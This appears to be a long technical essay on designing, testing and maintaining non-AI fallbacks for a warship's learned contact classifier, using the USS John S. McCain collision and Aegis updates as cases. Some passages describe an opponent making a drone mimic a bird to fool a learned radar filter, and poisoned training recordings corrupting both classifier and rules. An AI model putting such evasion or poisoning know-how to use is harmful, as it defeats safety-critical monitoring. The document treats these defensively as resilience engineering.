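One of the contacts is a missile, detected at 25 km and flying at 270 metres per second. It will arrive in about 93 seconds. As before, the interception must happen at least 5 km away and takes 13 seconds from the order, so the crew has 61 seconds to decide. In that time the operators can identify four contacts. If they take the contacts in random order, there is a 10% chance that the missile is among those four.

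The fallback must therefore rank contacts by urgency before anyone tries to identify them. The frigate's ranking by motion runs continuously, so it does this at once and puts the missile at or near the top. The operators should look at the missile first, even if the other 39 contacts stay unlabelled for ten minutes.

Average workload would not reveal this problem. At 1,000 tracks a day, a new one appears about every 86 seconds, and two operators can between them identify one every 15 seconds, so they would be busy only 17% of the time. The danger comes when the crew switches to the fallback and every contact loses its label at once, and again during an attack, when many contacts appear together. Keeping the classifier's old labels would shorten the queue, but if the crew has just stopped trusting the classifier, those labels are suspect too.

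If the rules run all the time, they can supply labels as soon as the system switches to fallback. If they label 30 of the 40 contacts, the operators need two and a half minutes to label the other ten, starting with the most urgent.

The crew can also watch a smaller area. If aircraft are spread evenly, halving the radius removes three-quarters of them and leaves ten. This only slightly reduces warning of a low missile, which the radar cannot detect beyond about 30 km, but it reduces warning of a high-altitude aircraft more. A commander who accepts the smaller area may need another ship to cover the rest.

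Manual plotting has a much lower limit. *Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance* (Lefford and Taubman, 1950) describes an experiment for the US Navy in which four naval officers worked in a mock-up of an early-warning aircraft's operations room. Each watched a radar screen on which 15 simulated targets appeared over 30 minutes. The officers marked an average of 5.26 positions a minute, however many targets there were. They noticed a new target within about six seconds on an empty screen, but took 81 seconds when 14 others were already there. With eight targets, they could no longer report on each one every minute.

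Finding a contact's speed takes at least two marked positions. At the rate in the experiment, two operators could mark about five contacts twice a minute, but 40 contacts only once every four minutes. When the officers estimated speed by eye, they guessed 130 knots too low on average, an error that would make the missile at 25 km seem 123 seconds away instead of 93. The traditional three-minute rule is more accurate. It gives a contact's speed in knots as the distance it covers in three minutes, in hundreds of yards, but the missile would arrive before the three minutes were up.

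The experiment is old and small, and its officers were new to the equipment. Displays have since improved, but crews may now have less practice at plotting. The results support using manual plotting for ship safety and for a few slow contacts, but not for missile defence.

### Learned parts hidden in the fallback

Switching off the classifier leaves any other learned components running. Suppose one of these on the frigate discards radar returns that look like birds or waves. The Kalman filter and the rules contain nothing learned, but they receive only the returns that component keeps.

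A filter that mistakes drones for birds can greatly reduce the chance of a track. Suppose the radar detects a small drone on 90% of sweeps, and the tracker opens a track after three detections in five sweeps. The chance of a track within the first five sweeps is then 99%. If the filter mistakes two-thirds of the drone's returns for birds, the tracker receives a detection on only 30% of sweeps, and the chance falls to 16%. The rules cannot classify a contact that has no track, so an opponent who had found a way to make a drone look like a bird would defeat both the classifier and its fallback.

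The frigate needs a path from the radar to the tracker that bypasses the learned filter. A conventional filter on that path might remove only returns that are too weak or stationary. It would let through more returns from birds and waves, so the tracker would open more false tracks, which the capacity figures above should include.

The fallback may also depend on learned components in less obvious ways. A learned tool may have produced the map of civil air routes that the rules consult, or engineers may have set the rules' thresholds by comparing them with the classifier's labels. The tracker may run on the same processors as the learned models and slow down when those models fail. Engineers can find such links by tracing each input to its origin, as they do when judging independence, and marking every learned step. They should do the same for manual plotting, which still needs a radar display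 that shows unfiltered returns.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks, and AWS explains why with an example from about 2001. Amazon's website had begun showing shipping speeds, which it read from a cache, a temporary copy of the data kept on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the main supply-chain database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would have lost only its display of shipping speeds.

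AWS argues that such failures are typical. A fallback is hard to test under the conditions that will trigger it, may contain faults that stay hidden for years, and adds load to a system already in trouble. AWS also asks why a system would not use its fallback all the time if the fallback is more reliable than the main path.

When the frigate's classifier fails, 40 contacts go to two operators whose normal work assumes that most contacts already have labels. If they also talk to aircraft by radio, that task will suffer too, as happened in the warehouses. The fallback must therefore limit the number of contacts it passes to people.

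The rules are more predictable than the classifier but leave more contacts unknown, so aboard a ship it is reasonable to prefer the classifier in normal conditions and the rules when something is wrong.

AWS's alternatives apply only partly to a ship. One is to make the main path more reliable, but an opponent will look for any remaining weakness. Another is to let the program that requested the result handle the error. On the frigate, that passes the problem to an officer, who still needs some way to identify the contact. A third is to send data ahead of time so that a later break in the link does not matter. This suits a ship well because the crew can load charts, air routes and flight schedules before leaving port.

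AWS most wants to avoid paths that run only in an emergency. It recommends running both paths continuously and treating both results as valid, in which case it no longer considers the second path a fallback. The frigate can run its rules continuously because they need little computing power. Continuous manual plotting would require two people to plot all day, so that skill depends on practice instead, and only testing can show how much practice is enough.

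The article also concedes that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, staff must write flight information on whiteboards, even though these are hard to read and keep current. A warship under attack is more like the airport than the website, because its crew cannot leave the task undone. Amazon's lesson still applies to functions in the convenience category, however, and when one fails, it is often best to do without it until someone repairs it.

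### AI that the ship can and cannot do without

Whether the frigate can do without its classifier depends partly on how the crew has come to use it. Babick, a retired naval officer who works for the company EdgeRunner, distinguishes an "augmentation layer" from "infrastructure". An augmentation layer improves performance but can be removed without leaving a gap, whereas the ship depends on infrastructure and removing it causes a failure. Babick argues that a destroyer's executive officer should treat onboard AI only as augmentation.

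*Less Is More* (2026) draws the same principle from a mobile word game in which a language model writes hints. If the model fails, the game shows generic hints from a template, and players can finish even if the model never answers successfully. Generic output is enough for a game but not for a naval command system, where a generic label does not help an operator tell a missile from an airliner.

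Babick would have the executive officer ask which manual processes exist if the AI fails, whether watchstanders can work without it, and whether the crew now relies on the tool for things it used to know. The answers can worsen over time. Babick points to satellite navigation, which weakened the fleet's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation. The frigate's classifier could begin as an aid and become essential without any change to its software, because operators stopped identifying contacts themselves.

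The opposing case is that some threats exceed what a ship can handle without AI. Warships already depend on ordinary computers for a similar reason. The US Navy developed its first digital command system, the Naval Tactical Data System, because fast aircraft and missiles could overwhelm crews who worked with grease pencils and voice reports. A rule against depending on computers would have limited crews to the five or so contacts that two people can plot by hand. If large raids of drones and missiles now overwhelm written rules in the same way, a ship that limits itself to what its fallback can do may lose even when all its equipment works.

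Suppose one design can stop 20 missiles in a raid when its AI works and none when the AI fails. A second design reserves money, computing power and training time for a fallback, and can stop 16 with the AI and 8 without it. If the AI works 95% of the time, the first design can stop 19 on average and the second 15.6. The first has the higher average whenever the AI works more than two-thirds of the time.

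The average is misleading if the opponent can choose when to attack. If the opponent disables the AI first, the first design stops no missiles and the second stops eight. Both designs can stop a raid of six missiles with the AI working, but only the second can do so without it. Only the first can stop all the missiles in a raid of 18, and only while its AI works.

Babick's rule is therefore sound for ship safety and for defence against a small attack, where a fallback can do the job. Following it for a large raid may be unaffordable, and the navy should then treat the AI as infrastructure and protect it with separate power, spare processors and an independent check. The captain also needs to know how many missiles the ship can stop without its AI. If the number is only eight, the captain can keep farther from the coast, or ask for a second ship, as soon as the AI fails.

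## How a fallback is tested before and during service

A captain who counts on stopping eight missiles without AI is relying on software, equipment and skills that the crew may not have used for months. A fault in any of these may stay hidden until the crew need the fallback, and engineers call this a latent fault. By contrast, the crew notice if the frigate's classifier stops, because they are waiting for its labels.

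### How a standby decays

Ordinary changes aboard can break a fallback without anyone noticing. For example, a software update may rename the altitude field in the track record, so the classification rules no longer find it. Damp may corrode a voice circuit that the crew use only for manual plotting. The two operators who know how to plot may leave the ship without anyone training their replacements. The classifier keeps working in each case, so no alarm sounds. Running the rules continuously reveals a fault in them only if someone checks their output.

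CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a set of lessons for US bridge crews, cites an earlier Navy study on how caution also fades, with people tending to slip back into bad habits about six months after a serious accident or scare. That figure is for habits, so a navy would still have to measure how fast operators forget how to plot.

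### The chance that a standby is dead when called

Let λ be the average number of latent faults a year and T the time between tests, in years. Assume that faults arise at a constant rate, that every test finds any fault present, and that the crew repair it at once. At a time t after a test, the standby has already failed with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives

chance that the standby is dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

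The approximation works when λT is small. A fault that arises at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. The table shows the result for one latent fault every two years (λ = 0.5).

| Time between tests | Approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% |

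These averages apply if the standby is needed at a random time. If an opponent attacked just before the yearly test, there would be a 39% chance that the standby had already failed.

The assumption that the test finds every fault matters more. Suppose a monthly check finds only 80% of faults, and the other 20% are found only in a full exercise once a year. The standby is then unavailable about 6.4% of the time, three times as often as with a perfect monthly test. Checking weekly would lower this only to about 5%, while a second full exercise each year would lower it to about 4%.

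A test can also create a fault. Naval Safety Command describes a ship whose rudders did not respond to the bridge helm after it left its pier. Rudder checks the previous day had left control at after steering, a station near the stern. When the bridge crew raised the alarm, the helmsman in after steering tried to take control with the switches and unknowingly transferred it back to the bridge. The crew took up to 20 minutes to resolve the problem, while tugs held the ship in place. If each test has a 1% chance of leaving the standby in the wrong state until the next test, the standby is unavailable at least 1% of the time, however often the crew test it. Each test should therefore end with a second person checking the settings.

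### Five ways to test a fallback

The methods below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Cost and risk rise in roughly the same order.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded missions through both paths | Whether the fallback's software handles real past data | How people cope, or how an opponent would react |
| Fault injection | Whether the monitor notices a chosen fault and the system switches | Anything about faults that nobody thought of |
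| Silent running beside the learned component | How the fallback performs in today's conditions | Whether the crew can work from its results |
| Planned switchover | Whether the switch, the crew and the return to normal work | Hidden dependence on the learned component, which is still running |
| Live trial with the learned component off | Whether the whole ship can do the task without it | Performance in the many situations that the trial leaves out |

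In a replay, engineers feed the same recorded radar data to the classifier and the rules, then compare the labels. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, calls this kind of comparison differential testing. A disagreement shows that at least one path is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. The manual also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The frigate's written rules should be tested on unseen data too, because engineers who chose the 100-metre altitude threshold from last year's recordings would learn little by testing on them again. The recording must also contain the raw radar returns, captured before any learned filter removes some of them.

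Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, for example by cutting the transponder feed, freezing the classifier's output or slowing its processor. A navy laboratory has done something similar with a prototype meant for tracking activity on aircraft carrier decks. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on images of digits turned by up to 10 degrees. It correctly read every digit turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. In a further simulation, the images turned gradually, and a monitor raised an alert when the classifier's confidence was too low to meet the requirements. The design allows the monitor to shut the classifier down, but the experiments covered monitoring and retraining, not what a deck crew would use after a shutdown.

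Testing a fallback against single faults is not enough, because several faults can occur together. USS *Gettysburg* had trouble with its identification equipment, data link and radar coverage on the same night. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Engineers can inject all of these combinations in a laboratory, but there are too many to inject more than a few at sea.

In silent running, the fallback processes live data, but its results go only to a log. In a month, the frigate collects about 30,000 labels to compare, in whatever weather it meets. But the operators still see the classifier's labels, so the queue of 40 unlabelled aircraft never forms.

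In a planned switchover, the fallback takes over while the classifier keeps running silently. Hershey and colleagues suggest designing ships' systems so that crews can practise with a simulated failure while normal processing continues in the background. The classifier can then return within one radar sweep if a real threat appears. However, any program with a hidden dependence on the classifier will also keep working. The crew can expose such a dependence only by stopping the classifier and every other learned component, including the radar filter.

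A live trial tests the fallback against real aircraft or target drones, but navies can afford few such trials. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, states that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, and the office relies on simulation to fill the gaps. Live trials are therefore best used to check predictions. If results from earlier switchovers to the fallback suggest that operators will identify four contacts in a minute, but they identify two in the trial, those results were too optimistic.

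An exercised fallback is one that regularly does the task under realistic conditions, with a record of the result. Years of running in the background do not meet that definition, because only a planned switchover or a live trial puts the fallback in charge.

### How many successes are enough

If a fallback fails in a share p of trials, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

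(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a fallback completes n trials without a failure, a navy can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 474 trials.

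If a fallback completes twelve monthly switchovers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per switchover is still 22% (the rule of three, 3/n, approximates this as 25%). Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 switchovers without a failure, which is nearly three years at two a week.

The crew could simulate ten attacks in each monthly switchover and reach 300 in 30 months. But the ten attacks in a switchover share the same operators, weather and equipment, so one wrong setting could spoil all of them. At best they count as ten independent trials of the rules, but they are closer to one trial of the crew. The test conditions also have to represent those of a real attack.

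Pooling fallback test results from several ships saves time if the ships are alike. Naval Safety Command counts more than 20 types of ship's control console in the US Navy and warns that skill on one may not carry over to another, even between ships of the same class. For the same reason, results from one ship may be a poor guide to how a fallback will work on another. A later software change can invalidate the results entirely.

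Similarly, if t years pass without a latent fault, λ is below about 3/t a year with 95% confidence. Two years without a fault therefore rule out only rates above 1.5 a year. At that rate, a standby with monthly tests would be dead about 6% of the time, not 2%.

### From Netflix to the casualty drill

Large computing services test their standbys by causing failures on purpose. Netflix takes away resources that its streaming service depends on, from single servers to whole regional distribution centres, to see whether the rest can keep working. Engineers can watch the failure while they are ready to stop it. Netflix calls the technique "chaos monkey", which Hershey and colleagues explain as releasing a monkey that stresses the system up to a controlled point, then putting it back in its cage.

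In 2019, the Applied Physics Laboratory team proposed adapting the technique to ships. A tool could imitate the effects of a cyberattack on a particular system and test how both the operators and the software respond. These tests need tighter limits on a ship than on a streaming service, because a crew cannot restart an engagement that a test disrupts.

Warship crews already rehearse "casualties", the naval term for failures and damage such as fire, flooding and loss of power, and this gives navies a framework for testing fallbacks. Hershey and colleagues found that most cyber training covered passwords and authorised software rather than this kind of rehearsal. They want the manuals that cover fire to include procedures for computer failures, drills to include such failures, and certifications and inspections to test them. Commanders above ship level would review the results and improve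 the procedures.

Traditional casualty procedures follow five steps, which fit the frigate's classifier well:

1. Put the ship in a safe condition: rank contacts by motion and prepare decoys.
2. Warn those affected: tell the operations room that the labels are suspect.
3. Isolate the system: block the classifier's messages to the track record.
4. Stop the spread: mark the labels it has already sent to other ships.
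5. Prepare for recovery: save the log and load the last approved version.

The proposal comes without results from ships, so its benefit at sea is an inference from computing and from other kinds of drill.

A drill that begins by announcing the fault leaves out the hardest part, which is identifying it. Naval Safety Command describes a ship whose gyrocompass displays went wrong while it was taking on supplies from another vessel alongside. The helmsman saw an apparent turn towards the other ship and applied up to 20 degrees of left rudder. The captain called a loss of steering, and the crew carried out an emergency breakaway correctly. The steering was in fact working, but earlier trouble with it had led them to expect another failure, and nobody had looked at the magnetic compass. For the frigate, a useful drill would start with a symptom, such as three airliners labelled as drones, and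 leave the crew to work out whether the classifier, the radar or the transponder was at fault.

### American test policy

Public policy supports only parts of this approach. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and the ability to return to earlier versions or safer modes. They must also use simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely, and assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. But the manual's procedures do not explicitly call for a trial in which the crew do the task with the AI off, so a test team could comply without running one. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the language-model assistant that summarises messages.

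The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output. It regards programs that follow human-written rules as "just software", to which standard methods apply. The frigate's scoring rules have two speed bands, three altitude bands, four transponder states (including broken equipment), three kinds of emission result and two distances of closest approach. Engineers can check all 144 combinations, but they have no such list for the classifier.

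More recent policy puts speed first. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must remove where they slow experiments and fielding. A board that meets monthly may waive requirements that are not in statute. Exercises that do not meaningfully incorporate AI face a funding review, and the memorandum makes no exception for practising without AI. An exercise with a planned switchover should still count as incorporating AI, since the AI is in charge at the start and end, but a long exercise with every learned component off might not. DOT&E has since said it will overhaul test policy and manuals with its partners, so the 2024 procedures may change.

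Navies publish very little about how they test fallbacks in practice. A navy may run combat-system trials with learned components switched off, or long drills without satellite navigation, and keep the results secret. Accident reports are often the best public evidence of how well a crew knows its backup systems.

### USS *John S. McCain*, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. No learned component was involved, but the crew were using a backup steering mode and did not understand how control could move between stations.

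The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) record that the crew checked the rudder the afternoon before and found that it worked. At 4.36 a.m. the captain ordered a change from automatic steering to "backup manual". According to gCaptain, he had come to distrust the ship's new navigation system, which kept reporting steering problems that were mostly false alarms, and often chose this mode. Soule, who reviewed the official findings, explains that backup manual let one person take steering control alone, whereas the normal computer-assisted mode required two people at different stations to act before control could move.

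| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed, and orders the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over speed |
| 5.20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering too, and nobody notices; the rudder moves to the centre and the ship drifts left |
| 5.21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 5.22:07 | The lee helm slows only the left propeller shaft, which turns the ship further left |
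| 5.23:01 | After steering takes control |
| 5.23:16 | The helm takes it back |
| 5.23:27 | After steering takes it again, the fifth transfer of steering |
| 5.23:58 | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer |

The steering worked throughout. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against a current, so centring it was enough to start the turn. The sailor in after steering made matters worse by taking control without checking the rudder setting there, which was 33 degrees left.

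An emergency button on the console would have restored manual control. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker. Soule notes that the helmsman thought the button would transfer control to after steering.

The U.S. Navy acknowledged in a statement that nobody on the bridge team, including the captain and executive officer, had proper training in operating the console during a steering casualty. Several watchstanders were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering from speed control in backup mode.

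The rudder check was only 16 hours old, so the latent-fault formula would have given a risk close to zero. The check showed that the rudder moved, but not whether the crew knew which station was moving it. Frequent use of the backup mode had not revealed the gap either, because steering a steady course in that mode does not involve handing over control under pressure.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the Navy's poor oversight as the main cause and the backup mode as a contributing factor. It recommends that similar destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, and that watchstanders demonstrate transfers of control between all bridge stations. The first recommendation restores the safeguard but gives crews less practice with the backup mode. They will stay familiar with it only if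 the Navy repeats the demonstration after they qualify.

One fallback did work that morning. The collision set off so many warnings on the bridge's electronic aids that the team no longer trusted them, so they brought the ship towards port by "seaman's eye", judging its position from what they could see. Bridge crews practise this kind of visual observation on every watch.

### The cost of exercising

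The main objection to regular switchovers is that they weaken the ship while they last. They can also be dangerous. The NTSB found that changing the *McCain*'s critical controls close to other vessels had increased the risk of an accident, so crews should practise switchovers in open water, or alongside a pier with simulated traffic.

The loss of readiness can be set against the benefit. Let h be the length of a drill in years and u the share of attacks in which the ship turns out to need its fallback. Assume, pessimistically, that an attack during a drill is as bad as an attack with a dead fallback. Then

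share of attacks that find the ship unprepared ≈ uλT/2 + h/T

Longer intervals between drills give latent faults in the fallback more time to go unnoticed, but the ship is also unprepared during each drill. The share of attacks that find it unprepared is lowest when the interval is T = √(2h/(λu)), where h is the length of a drill, λ is the rate of latent faults and u is the fraction of attacks that call for the fallback. For a two-hour drill, one latent fault every two years and a fallback that 5% of attacks call for, the best interval is about seven weeks. Monthly drills are nearly as good, leaving the ship unprepared for 0.4% of attacks, compared with 1.1% for yearly drills and more than 8% for daily drills. If the opponent always disables the classifier first, u is 1 and the best interval falls to 11 days.

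The objection therefore holds for very frequent drills but not for monthly ones. The actual risk is lower than the formula's estimate, because a captain can avoid drilling in dangerous waters and can end a switchover within seconds. A live trial with everything switched off takes longer to reverse and needs a safer place.

Exercises may also reveal weaknesses to an opponent. Someone listening from a distance might notice that the frigate makes more voice calls when its classifier is off, or learn how long the crew take to hail an unknown aircraft. Crews can reduce this risk by feeding recorded contacts to their own displays, keeping off the radio and varying the timing. It is also reasonable to keep the results secret, as long as the ship's crew and the engineers who maintain the fallback can see them.

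Embarrassment may be the harder problem, because a captain whose drills expose five faults can look worse than one who holds no drills. If promotion depends on clean results, crews will rehearse the scenario beforehand and hold the drill on an easy day. Inspectors could instead assess how many faults a crew found and how quickly it repaired them.

### What to record

The trial record should let someone who was not aboard estimate λ and judge whether the trial was representative. A pass mark alone is not enough for either. The entries below come from an invented drill on the frigate.

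| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Night, heavy rain; 38 real aircraft and two simulated missiles |
| Versions and settings | Rules version 12; tracker on its own processor |
| What the crew switched off | Classifier and learned radar filter, both confirmed stopped |
| People | Two operators, one in the first month aboard; no warning given |
| Times | Fault noticed after 20 seconds; rules in charge after 24; both missiles at the top of the list after 28; all contacts labelled after nine minutes |
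| Errors | One missile still "unknown" at the deadline; three airliners labelled "unknown" |
| Faults found | Rules could not read altitude, because of an update 12 days earlier |
| Repairs made beforehand | One voice circuit, that morning |
| Return to normal | Classifier back after 43 minutes; a second person checked every setting |
| Left out | No jamming; no weapons fired |

The age of each fault matters because it shows how long the ship had been without a working fallback. Repairs made before a drill matter for the same reason. If the crew fix a dead voice circuit on the morning of a drill and record only the drill, the fallback appears to have been ready all month. The circuit would have been unusable in an attack the night before, so the repair should count as a failure.

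## How a fallback goes out of date and how it is kept current

A crew can drill a fallback every month and still find it useless in an attack, because the drill may be as out of date as the fallback. If the simulated missiles behave like last year's missiles, rules written last year will rank them correctly. Such a drill can reveal broken parts, but it does not test whether the fallback still suits the current threat.

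A fallback is current if it still fits today's threats, the data formats of the systems around it, the ship's equipment and the people who must use it. Any of these can change while the fallback stays the same. Learned components also go out of date, and CISA and its partners list "model drift", a loss of accuracy on data unlike the training data, among the risks of AI in industrial control. But a navy that relies on a classifier every day has a strong reason to keep retraining it, and much less reason to revisit fallback rules that the crew rarely use.

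### Two update cycles on Aegis

The American Aegis system shows how a learned component could change faster than its fallback. Lockheed Martin explained in April 2026 that ships used to receive lessons from a mission through updates to the combat system's software, which took weeks or months because combat software needs extensive certification and testing. Ships now receive these lessons in days or hours as new files of learned weights, while the certified software underneath stays the same. The company hopes to shorten the cycle to almost real time.

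Written rules cannot be updated by loading new weights, as a learned component can. If a rule is part of the certified software, changing it means going through the slower process for updating that software. The learned component could therefore recognise a drone that appeared this month while the rules cover only last year's drones. This drift is inferred from the two update timetables, and Lockheed Martin does not report it. The company's account also does not cover what Aegis would use if a learned component failed.

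The size of the gap depends on the time T between releases and the time L needed to prepare each one:

average age of the knowledge aboard = L + T/2

Suppose the frigate's classifier receives new weights every week after one day of preparation, while its rules change every six months after 60 days of certification. On average, the classifier's information is then 4.5 days old and the rules' information is 151 days old. If opponents introduce six new or altered threats a year, the rules typically lack two or three of them, and four just before a release, while the classifier usually lacks none.

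Public evidence from the Red Sea suggests the gap can be smaller (Eckstein, 2024, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*). After the destroyer USS *Carney* first shot down Houthi missiles in October 2023, ships sent a "storyboard" of each engagement, with radar and combat-system data, to a team of Navy and industry specialists. The team sent advice on tactics and settings directly to the ships and looked for possible changes to Aegis. A process called Speed to Capability let the Navy field small software changes without waiting for the next major upgrade. By March 2024, some ships in the region had updates that helped them counter drones.

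The ordinary software path therefore delivered at least some changes within five months. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the effort, would not discuss the changes, so it is unclear whether they altered written rules, learned weights or something else. Navies rarely publish how often they revise such rules.

### Adding a drone to the rules

The frigate's classification rules depend on a threat library, which lists known weapons and aircraft with features that sensors can measure, such as speed, height and radio signals. The natural way to cover new threats is to update the library on a schedule, perhaps monthly, with extra releases for urgent cases.

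Even a small update can have side effects. Under the frigate's scoring rules, a small drone flying towards the ship at a height of 150 m scores 3, one point short of "threat". Engineers could catch it by raising the altitude limit for the three low-altitude points from 100 m to 200 m. The drone would then score 6, but so would a light aircraft on the same path with no transponder. A narrower change is to add two points for the radio link that controls this type of drone, which raises the drone's score to 5 and leaves the light aircraft at 3. A drone that follows a preset route without a radio link would also stay at 3, so it would still not be classed as a threat.

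The new radio signal increases the rules' possible combinations of evidence from 144 to 192. Engineers can still check them all before release, then replay old recordings to see which past contacts the updated rules would label differently.

Rules based on physical limits, such as the fact that an airliner does not cruise at an altitude of five metres, can stay unchanged for a long time. The entries most likely to go out of date are those that describe an opponent's choices, such as which frequency a drone uses.

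### Altitude in feet

A change in a data format can leave a fallback's rules running but no longer working correctly. CISA and its partners warn that differences in data formats make it harder to integrate AI with older equipment. The same problem can affect a fallback when engineers redesign the data around a new learned component.

Suppose a release changes altitude in the track record from metres to feet, and nobody tells the team that maintains the rules. A missile at 10 m now appears as 33, still below the 100-metre threshold, and an airliner at 10,000 m appears as about 32,800, still above the 6,000-metre threshold, so both keep their correct scores. But a jet-powered drone flying at 180 metres per second at a height of 50 m appears as 164, loses its three points for low altitude and drops from "threat" to "unknown".

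An interface test that used only the missile and the airliner would pass. The test set therefore needs contacts just below and just above every threshold, such as 99 m and 101 m. A contact at 99 m would appear as 325, and the test would fail. Engineers should run this test with every release of any system that supplies the rules, including releases that are not meant to change the rules.

### After a refit

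A refit may replace the radar, the consoles or the processors. Suppose the frigate gets a radar with a typical error of 30 m, but the conventional tracker still assumes 100 m. If the tracker's prediction also has a typical error of 100 m, it gives prediction and measurement equal weight, and the blended position has a typical error of 52 m. With the correct setting, it would give the radar 92% of the weight and the error would be 29 m. The tracker still works, so no alarm sounds, but the crew benefits much less from the new radar whenever they depend on the fallback.

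After a refit, new consoles may have no screen that shows the unfiltered radar returns needed for manual plotting. Replacing the radar can also make the ship's spare classifier unreliable, because the spare is the previous approved version and was trained on data from the old radar. A navy should therefore repeat the full set of fallback tests after a refit, including one with every learned component off, before relying on the fallback again.

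### When one update reaches both

The cheapest way to keep the fallback's rules current is to have the same analysts derive them from the same recordings as the classifier and send them through the same delivery system. One poisoned recording or wrong label can then cause errors in both the rules and the classifier, even if the update is correctly signed.

The Red Sea effort shows why a shared pipeline is attractive. Data from the same engagements shaped tactics, crew training and Aegis software within months, probably faster than two separate teams would have managed. But a misreading of one engagement could have affected the tactics, the training and the software.

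Designers have at least three ways to reduce this risk.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release: the rules receive a change some time after the classifier | A bad update that somebody discovers during the delay | The rules stay behind, and a dormant fault may outlast the delay |
| Separate data: another team writes the rules from other evidence | Poisoned or mislabelled data in one collection | It costs more, and both teams may depend on the same few engagements |
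| Frozen core: only a small table of entries can change | An update that alters the tracker or overrides physical limits | A wrong entry can still do harm within the permitted limits |

The value of a delay depends on how quickly someone finds a bad update. If discovery takes 30 days on average and the chance of discovery is the same each day, a 30-day delay lets 37% of bad updates through to the rules. A 90-day delay lets through 5%, but at six new threats a year it leaves the rules one or two further threats behind. A delay offers no protection against a poisoned entry that causes trouble only when a particular contact appears.

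Fast updates create a similar problem for the ship's spare classifier. With weekly releases, the previous version is only a week old. If poisoned recordings entered the training data a month ago, the last four versions may all contain the fault. The ship should also carry an older version, even though it can identify fewer threats.

The rules and the classifier are most independent when their data comes from separate sources. The rules team could use measurements of a captured drone or an ally's recordings, while the classifier learns from the fleet's own missions. If only one ship has met a threat, there may be no second source, and both teams would have to work from the same few minutes of data.

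In the third arrangement, the core contains the tracker, the scoring arithmetic and the physical limits, and changes only after full certification. The table holds the library entries and their points, so two people can read every change. The core can also reject any table that shifts a contact's total by more than six points from the last fully certified version. The missile that scores 8 could then fall no lower than 2, and the airliner that scores −3 could rise no higher than 3. At those scores, both would become "unknown". This would give the operators more work, but it would not hide the missile or mark the airliner for attack.

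A frozen core with a small table is the best starting point for the frigate, because it limits the damage even if nobody notices a bad update. The navy can add separate data where it exists. It can also vary the delay, releasing entries for new weapons at once but holding back any change that makes contacts look more harmless. In an emergency, a commander may reasonably prefer a current table from the shared pipeline to an independent one that misses the weapon now hitting ships. The crew should then know that the classifier and the rules no longer count as independent for that weapon.

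### Celestial navigation

Human skill also needs maintenance. The US Navy dropped and later restored one manual backup, celestial navigation. This method finds a ship's position without a satellite signal, by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon.

According to the U.S. Navy, its university officer-training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and the Naval Academy dropped it in 2006. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) dates the end of the Academy's courses to 1998. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy ended all such training in 2006 and resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks. An instructor said the problem with relying on computers is that "there's no backup".

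The restored course teaches only a small part of the skill. Midshipmen receive three hours on the principles within a broader navigation course. The magazine Ocean Navigator objected that this was only a survey and left out the core sextant work. A new officer may therefore understand the method without being able to fix a ship's position from a moving deck.

Babick blames GPS for the decline and warns that AI could repeat it faster. The dates fit this account, although they show when the Navy taught navigation and don't measure how well its officers navigated. They also show that forgetting was not the only cause, because the Navy stopped the training and officers who entered during the gap had little or nothing to forget. An officer commissioned in 2007 could command a destroyer by the mid-2020s, so such a gap can leave the people who are supposed to supervise the fallback untrained in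 it.

The same could happen on the frigate if a navy removed manual plotting from its courses because the classifier worked well. Navies should keep a few people who can perform and teach the skill, since restoring it without them takes much longer.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

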